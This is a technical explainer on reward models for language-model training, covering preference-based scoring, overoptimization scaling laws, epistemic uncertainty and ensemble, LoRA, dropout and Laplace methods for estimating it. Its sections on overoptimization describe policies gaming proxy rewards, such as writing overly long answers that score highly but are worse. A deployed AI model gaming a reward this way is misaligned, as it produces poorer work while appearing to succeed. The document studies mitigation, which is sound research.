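# Ensembles and Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Language-Model Reward Models

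## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to be uncertain?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use that number to train other language models, or to pick the best of several responses from a language model. The reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons between responses, but it has to score a much wider range of text, and the score alone doesn't show whether it is well founded or a guess. Researchers therefore try to estimate a second number, which measures how uncertain the score is because of what the model hasn't learned. They most often get it from an ensemble, meaning several reward models whose scores they compare.

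### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a recipe for reward models that has since become standard. They showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and gathered about 65,000 such choices. To make the reward model, they took a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a small layer that outputs one number. The language model is the reward model's backbone, and the added layer is its head.

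Labelers choose between responses; they do not hand out scores. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses, and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average over all comparisons of

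loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response that the labeler chose and y⁻ the one that the labeler rejected. A tie costs 0.69. A lead of 3 for the chosen response costs 0.05, and a lead of 3 for the rejected one costs 3.05.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss, so a score means nothing by itself, and two reward models can agree on every comparison even if their raw scores differ widely. Comparing scores across models therefore requires setting a common zero first.

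### What the score is for

The model that writes the responses is the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights toward responses with higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The policy gives response y the probability π(y|x), and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a reference policy, here the model before reinforcement learning. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It is a crude safeguard against the reward model's uncertainty,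 because it depends on distance from the reference and not on how uncertain the reward model is about a particular response.

The policy that maximizes this penalized reward has a simple closed form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use as their starting point:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The exponential magnifies errors in the score. With β at 0.1, a response scored 0.5 too high becomes about 150 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored responses.

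Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. The policy generates n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Papers commonly give the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible responses, equally likely, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the n samples hardly ever repeat, which is likely with long free-form answers.

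### Overoptimization

If a developer pushes either method far enough, the score goes on rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for them. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that two curves fitted the results:

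best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score stopped rising sooner but was no higher at the same divergence, though they warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score.

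More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and derived a limit on the gain. If the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of m draws lies about s√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so no method can gain much more than s√(2 log 2M) from them. A KL budget of K separately caps the gain at s√(2K). The sensible budget therefore grows like log M, because a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

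The argument is stylized, since in it a comparison carries no information about any response outside the pair. But the best gold scores in the experiment did follow √(log M) closely, and that quantity grows by only 40% when the dataset grows from 600 comparisons to 300,000. (For the smallest proxies plain log M fitted about as well, so the slowness is more certain than the exact curve.)

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to a change in the responses, since simple noise would shrink the gains without turning them into losses. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, then a response that scores one point higher is still half a point better on average. But suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model may then learn that longer is always better, and a policy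 that optimizes the score will write ever longer answers, beyond the lengths at which this is true. Such answers are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the reward model learned from, and the link between score and quality weakens there. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Optimization makes such errors more common than chance would, because it favors the highest-scoring responses, which include those the reward model overrates.

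The gold-model setup has its own weaknesses. Gao and colleagues' gold labels were perfectly consistent, whereas human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the setup with a quarter of the labels deliberately made wrong. Gao and colleagues also worried that reward models may be too similar for one to stand in for human judgment.

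### Ignorance and noise

A developer who could see where the reward model was guessing could steer the policy away from those responses. But a probability near 0.5 can come from two different sources. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might reasonably give 0.5 in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from variation in the outcome itself and remains however much data of the same kind anyone collects. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

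Preference labels involve both aleatoric uncertainty, from disagreement among labelers, and epistemic uncertainty, from gaps in what the model has learned. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time when comparing summaries, even though they had defined the task themselves. A reward model that predicts 0.6 for a close pair may be correctly predicting that labelers split 60 to 40, or it may output 0.6 because nothing in its training resembled either response. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the model's inputs, since a model given the labeler's identity could predict some choices that otherwise look random. It is hard to determine whether the two can be cleanly separated in real preference labels.

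More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample to the textbook definition. Inputs fall into two regions, A and B, and a hidden coin flip determines the label in B. All the training data come from A, where the labels are random and independent of the hidden coin. Even a million more examples from A would not reduce the uncertainty about B, but a single example from B would remove it. If a small share q of the training data does come from B, the number of examples the learner needs scales as 1/q. For a reward model, region B might be the very long answers that only an optimized policy writes, and collecting more of the data a developer already has may not reduce the model's uncertainty about them.

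### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A single reward model gives one probability per comparison. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a single probability cannot express epistemic uncertainty, because training selects one model and discards the other candidates. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires a range of plausible models. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived two ways to use such a range to split total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, applies both to preference labels.

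Let Y be 1 if the labeler chooses y over y′ and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of Y = 1 according to one ensemble member. A yes/no label with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The variance of Y over the whole ensemble is then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The term Var(p) is the variance of the members' predictions and measures epistemic uncertainty. The term E[p(1 − p)] is the label variance that each member expects, averaged over members, and measures aleatoric uncertainty. The same split works with entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures uncertainty in bits:

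H(average p) = I + average H(p)

Here, I is the mutual information between the label and the model, or how much we would learn on average from one label about which member is right.

Take two ensembles of five members, each looking at one pair of responses:

| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
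| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.26 bits |

In the right-hand column, the members' predictions differ from their average by 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the mean of the squared differences is 0.08. Someone who saw only the average probability would treat the two pairs as equally doubtful, even though the ensemble predicts that people will split evenly on the left-hand pair, while its members disagree about the right-hand pair.

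The zero on the left means only that the five members agree. If all five had learned the same error about length, they would assign the same probabilities, and the formula would give zero epistemic uncertainty for a response they all overrate.

The measured uncertainty also depends on whether one uses the spread of probabilities or of scores. The five probabilities on the right correspond to score differences of −2.2, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 2.2. Adding 5 to each difference leaves their spread unchanged, but the probabilities now range from 0.94 to 0.999 and the epistemic variance drops from 0.08 to less than 0.001. The members then agree on which response people would choose but still disagree on how much better it is, which affects a policy trained on the scores. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that each response has one fixed true reward and that all the randomness lies in the labeler's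 choice. Under that assumption, any real uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

Developers can use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in two opposite ways. When optimizing a policy, they can lower the reward of uncertain responses so that the policy avoids scores that may be unreliable. They can also seek out those responses when collecting data and ask people to label them. Depeweg and colleagues show that the mutual information I is also how much one more label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's weights.

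## How does an ensemble of reward models estimate uncertainty, and what does it cost?

The members of an ensemble fit the same human comparisons but differ in some other respect, such as the random weights they started from. Where the comparisons settle what the score should be, the members ought to agree. Where the comparisons leave the score open, each member's score depends on its starting point, and the scores spread out. With k members, the usual estimates are the mean of the scores and their standard deviation:

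score: r̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σ rᵢ(x, y)

uncertainty: u(x, y) = √[(1/k) Σ (rᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))²]

The spread in the members' scores is only as informative as the differences between the members. The most reliable way to make members differ is to give each one its own full network, but a reward model is as big as a language model. Most designs are attempts to get useful differences while duplicating less of the network.

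### Ways to build the members

The method that takes the most compute is to pretrain every member separately. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models, from a family of Google language models, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size used the same body of web text and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model on preference data with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble consists of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a finetune ensemble consists of five that share a pretraining seed but have different fine-tuning seeds.

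Pretraining takes far more compute than the other steps. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (word pieces). Finetuning a reward model for one pass over 60,000 comparisons, each with two 500-token texts, uses 60 million tokens, about 33,000 times fewer. Once trained, though, a pretrain ensemble takes no more compute to run than a finetune ensemble, and other teams can reuse the pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues published theirs, and found that pretrain ensembles generalized better than finetune ensembles.

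Most developers start all members from one pretrained model, so the members begin with the same learned representation of text. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied the pretrained weights into each member, replaced the final layer with a random one, and fine-tuned the whole network, which left the members with different weights in every layer. An ensemble of k such models takes k rounds of fine-tuning and k times the storage, and every response must pass through k networks.

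Members can also learn from different data. In Gleave and Irving's version of bootstrapping, each comparison got a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability, and kept that weight throughout training. This added no storage, but each member learned from only about half the comparisons, and any two members had about half of their data in common. They found no statistically significant improvement from bootstrapping in how well the spread tracked errors. Adding members, from 3 up to 42, helped more.

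LoRA adapters avoid copying the backbone. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, member i uses

Wᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ

where W stays frozen, Aᵢ has r rows and d columns, and Bᵢ has d rows and r columns. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, the two small matrices hold 131,072 numbers and W holds 16.8 million. The members share W and differ in their adapters and heads. This saves memory but little computation at scoring time, because each adapter changes the intermediate results that later layers work on, so each member still needs its own pass through the network.

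A design that needs less compute shares one backbone among all the members and gives each member its own head. The backbone turns a response into a feature vector, so one pass through it is enough for all the heads to score the response. The heads can be single linear layers on a backbone that trains along with them, or small networks on a frozen backbone. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a 2026 system for collecting preference data, uses the frozen version, and *RewardUQ* tested it with 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. With a frozen backbone, a developer can compute the feature vectors once and reuse them whenever the heads are retrained. However, the heads can disagree only about what is in the features. If the backbone gives a good answer and a bad one the same feature vector, each head will score them equally.

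Monte Carlo dropout gets all the members of an ensemble from one trained model, so only that model has to be stored. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of a layer's units to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, score the same response several times, and treat each random pattern of zeroed units as a member. If dropout is spread through the network, each pattern needs a full pass, but if it comes just before the last layer, only that layer has to run again.

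The weakness of dropout is that its spread depends heavily on a setting the developer chooses. Suppose the last layer computes a score Σ wⱼzⱼ from features zⱼ with weights wⱼ, and the remaining units are scaled up by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average score the same. Then the variance across dropout patterns is

[p/(1 − p)] Σ (wⱼzⱼ)²

For a given set of weights, raising the dropout rate p from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies this variance by nine without changing what the model has learned. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) identifies this dependence as the main reason Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates are less well calibrated than those of ensembles.

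### A worked count

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give simple formulas for the size of three designs. If M is the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in a linear head and A the number in an adapter, then k members need

full ensemble: k(M + L)

LoRA ensemble: M + kL + kA

linear heads on one backbone: M + kL

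An ensemble might have five members and a backbone with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 features. A linear head for this backbone has 4,097 parameters, and a head like those in *RewardUQ* has about 540,000. A rank-16 adapter on the four attention matrices of every layer has 32 × 4 × 131,072, or about 16.8 million, parameters.

| Construction | Trained parameters | Stored parameters | Backbone passes per response |
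|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | 35 billion, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 35 billion | 5 |
| Full fine-tunes, with or without bootstrapping | 35 billion | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA adapters and linear heads | 84 million | 7.08 billion | 5 |
| Linear heads, trainable backbone | 7 billion | 7 billion | 1 |
| Small-network heads, frozen backbone | 2.7 million | 7.003 billion | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 5 patterns | 7 billion | 7 billion | 5, or 1 with dropout only before the last layer |

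At two bytes per parameter, the full ensemble takes 70 GB and the others about 14 GB. Training needs far more memory because the optimizer keeps several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per trained parameter, or 112 GB for one full fine-tune. A developer can train the members one after another, which takes five times as long as training one but no more memory. Reinforcement learning, though, normally requires loading all the members at once, along with the policy and its reference model.

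Memory is usually a bigger obstacle than the extra passes, because each member scores a finished response in one parallel pass, whereas the policy needed a pass for every token it wrote. Zhang and colleagues could not run their full ensemble, which had only three members, in reinforcement learning because it required loading several reward models.

### Giving the members a common zero

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each member can add its own constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes statistics such as the minimum and the median meaningless. The standard deviation of raw scores is meaningless for the same reason.

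In this example, two members each score the responses y and y′ to one prompt:

| | Member 1 (y, y′) | Member 2 (y, y′) | Leads of y over y′ | Raw spread on y | Centered spread on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 3, 1 | −4, −6 | 2 and 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Opposite preferences | 2, 0 | 2, 4 | 2 and −2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, both members predict that 88% of people would choose y, yet their scores for y are 7 points apart. In the second row, they give y the same score but disagree about which response is better. The raw spread in scores for y is therefore large when the members agree and zero when they disagree. Centering subtracts each member's average score for the two responses from its scores. After centering, both members score the responses 1 and −1 in the first row, while in the second row they give each response opposite values.

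Taking the minimum fails in a different way. In the first row, member 2 scores both responses lower than member 1 does, so the minimum is member 2's score each time and member 1 has no influence.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero during training by adding a penalty to each member's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here η is a small positive number. In the first row, the penalty is 16η for member 1's scores of 3 and 1, and 100η for member 2's scores. Changing each member's scores to 1 and −1 would reduce the penalty to zero and keep the difference of 2 that the comparison data support.

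With one pair per prompt, the penalty doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but it can when a response appears in several pairs. If people prefer a to b and b to c, the penalty is zero for both pairs only if a and c have the same score, which contradicts the comparisons. This is a good reason to keep η small. The penalty also applies only to training pairs, so ensemble members may still place zero at different points on an unfamiliar prompt.

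Some designs don't need the penalty. Gleave and Irving took the variance of the members' predicted preference probabilities, and the constants cancel in those probabilities. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses have no free constant, because the rating scale fixes the zero. *RewardUQ* also tested Monte Carlo dropout on a policy trained directly on comparisons. The policy's implied score for a response is proportional to log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Under any one dropout pattern, the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so its scores can't all rise by the same amount.

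### Keeping the members different

Members that share most of their weights can converge on nearly the same function. Linear heads on a frozen backbone are an extreme case. Their loss is convex, and with the usual L2 penalty it has exactly one minimum. Heads trained to convergence therefore reach the same weights wherever they started, and the spread disappears.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) therefore pulls each head toward its own random starting weights instead. The loss for head i includes the centering penalty and the term

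ζ‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²

where θᵢ are the head's current weights, θᵢ⁰ its starting weights and ζ the strength of the pull.

Suppose there are two features, and the two responses in every training pair differ only in the first. The data fix the weight on the first feature and leave the second weight free. If one head starts with a second weight of 0.3 and another with −0.5, training leaves those values unchanged. On a new response where the second feature is 10, these weights add 3 to one score and −5 to the other, so the spread is 4. On responses without the second feature, the heads still agree. If the loss had pulled both second weights to zero, the heads would also agree on the new response, even though nothing in the data justified their agreement.

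The size of this spread is partly arbitrary, since doubling the starting weights would double it. A strong pull toward the starting weights also keeps a head from fitting the comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* makes ζ decay exponentially as data accumulate, on the grounds that the pull matters most early, when training steps are large. *RewardUQ* used the same two penalties and tuned the strength of each. The best setting had no pull for some backbones and no centering for others, so neither penalty is always needed.

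LoRA ensembles can also be too uniform. The matrices Bᵢ start at zero, so at first every member has exactly the same backbone. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that different random starts for the Aᵢ did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates, and added a term that rewards differences between the adapters. They stack the members' matrices A₁ to A_k into one tall matrix A and maximize

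log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) + λ‖A‖∗ / ‖A‖_F

Here λ is the weight of the diversity term, which is averaged over the adapted layers. The nuclear norm ‖A‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of A, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by it ensures that larger weights alone do not improve the diversity term.

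In an ensemble of two rank-1 members, each member's matrix can be a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the stack has singular values √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 2/√2, about 1.41. The ratio is a smooth substitute for the number of independent directions, which is hard to maximize directly.

Zhai and colleagues tested ensembles of five on two human preference datasets. They report accuracy on held-out comparisons and calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies:

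| Backbone | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million parameters | One full fine-tune | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One full fine-tune | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term made no real difference for the small model and improved the larger one by one percentage point. The large calibration errors mean little in absolute terms, because Zhai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the largest lead in the test set counted as 99% confidence. The comparison also lacks an ensemble of full fine-tunes, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by using adapters instead.

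In reinforcement learning on the summarization task, the ordinary LoRA ensemble's spread rose sharply while the KL divergence from the initial policy was still below 50. The spread therefore did little to separate good responses in that range from those of overoptimized policies, at divergences of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's spread grew steadily. Overoptimization still occurred when the policy was trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score, but subtracting a multiple of the spread from that score prevented it in these runs.

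In Zhai and colleagues' formula, only the members' average score has to fit the comparisons. One member can score a training pair wrongly as long as the others' scores offset the error, so part of the spread in their scores may come from this freedom rather than from a lack of data. The five adapters make up 1.25% of Llama 2's parameters, close to the 84 million counted above, but calculating the singular values adds training time.

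### What the cheaper designs gave up

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared the full ensemble, LoRA adapters and linear heads. Each ensemble had three members built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4 judged the resulting responses against a fixed baseline. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 200, all three ensembles beat a single reward model, and the full and LoRA ensembles did best. In reinforcement learning, where the full ensemble could not run, the LoRA ensemble beat the linear heads.

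On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained with linear heads 4.20 ± 0.10. That gap is small next to the margins of error. (Zhang and colleagues also list 4.16 for the full ensemble, which is hard to interpret, since the scores are for policies from reinforcement learning.)

The LoRA ensemble also took more computation to train than its parameter count suggests. Adapters performed poorly on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards, so the team first fine-tuned the whole backbone with three linear heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on a second dataset of human preferences. Some of LoRA's advantage could come from this schedule, which put the human data last. The main results used only the mean of the three scores, and subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation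 made no significant difference. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about the benefits of averaging than about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

Linear heads did better in a test by Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They compared this with an ensemble of three complete reward models of the same size, using a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to compute the gold score. Over 15 epochs of reinforcement learning, the two ensembles reached similar gold scores, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model.

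The shared version needed one epoch of reward-model training, while each member of the full ensemble needed at least three. After only one epoch, the full ensemble failed to prevent overoptimization. The shared version therefore saves even more compute, but the result also shows how much such comparisons depend on training details. Ahmed and colleagues trained the heads with the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't fix the zero point of each head's scores. The lowest score may therefore sometimes have come from the head with the lowest zero point, rather than from real doubt about a response.

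Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that three heads may be close to the best number, because more could add noise. Gleave and Irving's results suggest the opposite, but they measured how well the spread tracked errors, while Ahmed and colleagues measured how well the resulting policy performed. The two goals may require different ensemble sizes.

By 2026, heads on a frozen backbone had become a practical choice, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. *RewardUQ* found that they work much better on a backbone already trained as a reward model, and that they perform worse than LoRA adapters and dropout on a general-purpose language model. Zhang and colleagues' adapters also performed poorly on a backbone without reward-model training. These results suggest that ensemble members can share most of a network if the shared part has already learned about preferences.

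Monte Carlo dropout has had uneven results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three datasets in which the model predicts a numerical rating. The alternatives included an ordinary ensemble and a packed ensemble, which fits several smaller networks inside one. For each method, they measured the mean squared error on the half of the test examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

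| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.103 |

Dropout had the same error as the ordinary ensemble on HelpSteer, twice the error on UltraFeedback, and a lower error on PKU-SafeRLHF. Because each method makes its own predictions, a lower error can come from better predictions as well as from better estimates of which predictions are reliable. Pan and colleagues consider ensembles too computationally demanding to run during reinforcement learning. That objection is fair for five complete copies of a large model, but it hardly applies to five small heads on one backbone.

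## How can a single trained reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from a single trained model, using the curvature of the loss around its minimum. A weight is more uncertain the further it can move without making the labelers' choices much less probable. The method can therefore estimate uncertainty for a linear head on a frozen backbone, even though an ensemble of such heads shows no spread because they all converge to the same minimum.

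### The Bayesian last layer

With z as the backbone's feature vector, a linear head computes the score as r = θ · z. A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior, which describes what the weights θ might be before any comparisons come in. The usual choice is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the labelers' choices to give the posterior, the distribution over θ after seeing the data. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

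J(θ) = Σ −log σ(θ · d) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where d = z⁺ − z⁻ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and the sum runs over all comparisons. This is the ordinary training loss with an L2 penalty, so the trained weights θ̂ are the most probable weights, or the mode of the posterior.

At θ̂ the slope of J is zero. Close to it, J is therefore approximately a quadratic bowl:

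J(θ) ≈ J(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. A quadratic negative logarithm means a Gaussian distribution, here with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Differentiating the loss twice gives

H = Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) ddᵀ + λI, with m = θ̂ · d

Since the score is θ · z, its variance is zᵀH⁻¹z, and the uncertainty is

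u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Each comparison adds to H only in the direction in which its two responses differ. The size of the addition is scaled by a factor that is largest, at 0.25, when the model scores the two responses equally, and falls to 0.045 when their scores differ by 3. For given weights, the factor doesn't depend on which response the labeler chose, so a comparison that contradicts the model's ranking reduces the estimated uncertainty as much as one that agrees with it.

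*RewardUQ* leaves the factors out so new comparisons can be added to H without recomputing the old terms. When the data outweigh the prior, omitting the factors cuts u to half or less, so u needs rescaling before it can be used as a margin of error.

Restricting the method to the last layer keeps H manageable. With 4,096 features, H has 16.8 million entries, whereas a Hessian over all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. Another reason, given by Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, is that the Hessian of a full network may be indefinite, which would imply negative variances in some directions. They applied the method to an already trained reward model with 70 million parameters, only about 512 of them in the head, and used the result to choose which comparisons to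 request.

### A two-feature example

Suppose that a backbone has two features, λ is 1, and the responses in 396 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. If the model considers every pair nearly tied, the comparisons add 396 × 0.25 = 99 to the first diagonal entry of H and nothing to the second:

H = diag(100, 1)

A response with features z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. A response with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because no comparison has tested the second weight. That value comes entirely from the prior, so it would be 0.5 with λ = 4. The uncertainty along the first feature depends mostly on the data, and four times as many comparisons would roughly halve it.

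### One response or two

Labelers and training algorithms compare responses, so what usually matters is the uncertainty of a difference between two scores. For responses with features z and z′ it is

u(y, y′) = √[(z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)]

Calculating an interval for each score and then combining the two gives a different answer. If y has features (1, 1) and y′ has (0, 1), their separate uncertainties are 1.005 and 1, nearly all of it from the second weight. But both scores use the same second weight. If it is too high by 0.7, both scores are too high by 0.7 and the lead of y over y′ is unaffected. The features differ by (1, 0), so the uncertainty of the lead is only 0.1. The correlation appears as the last term in the variance of the difference:

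u(y)² + u(y′)² − 2zᵀH⁻¹z′ = 1.01 + 1 − 2 = 0.01

*RewardUQ* computes its bounds on preference probabilities from a separate interval for each response's score. The upper bound uses the highest plausible score for y and the lowest for y′, and the lower bound uses the reverse. If y leads by 1 in the example and each interval extends one standard deviation either way, the bounds are 27% and 95%, compared with 71% and 75% from the pair formula. Separate intervals never give a narrower range for the lead than the pair formula does, but the range can be so wide that a preference looks uncertain when the data have settled it.

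The pair formula is also unaffected by the arbitrary zero point of reward scores. A feature that describes only the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out of every d and its weight cannot be learned from comparisons. The single-response formula may give a high uncertainty because of such a feature, even though the feature cannot affect any choice between responses to that prompt.

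Many reinforcement-learning algorithms sample a group of responses to one prompt and compare each score with the group's average. The difference is the response's advantage, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the last-layer approximation gives the probability that this sign is wrong as

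Φ(−|A|/s), with s = √[(z − z̄)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z̄)]

where A is the advantage, z̄ the average feature vector of the group and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, an advantage of 0.2 has a 2% chance of the wrong sign if the response differs from the average by 1 in the first feature, and a 42% chance if it differs by 1 in the second.

### The blind spot of fixed features

Suppose that the backbone also maps a bad response to (1, 0), such as an answer with an invented citation, because the features capture its scholarly tone but not the fact that the citation is invented. The head gives it the same score as a good response with those features, and the same uncertainty of 0.1. Asking people to compare the two would not help, because their feature difference is zero. The comparison adds nothing to H, and its loss stays at 0.69 whatever the head's weights are. The formula measures uncertainty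 about how much weight each feature deserves, on the assumption that the features contain whatever distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

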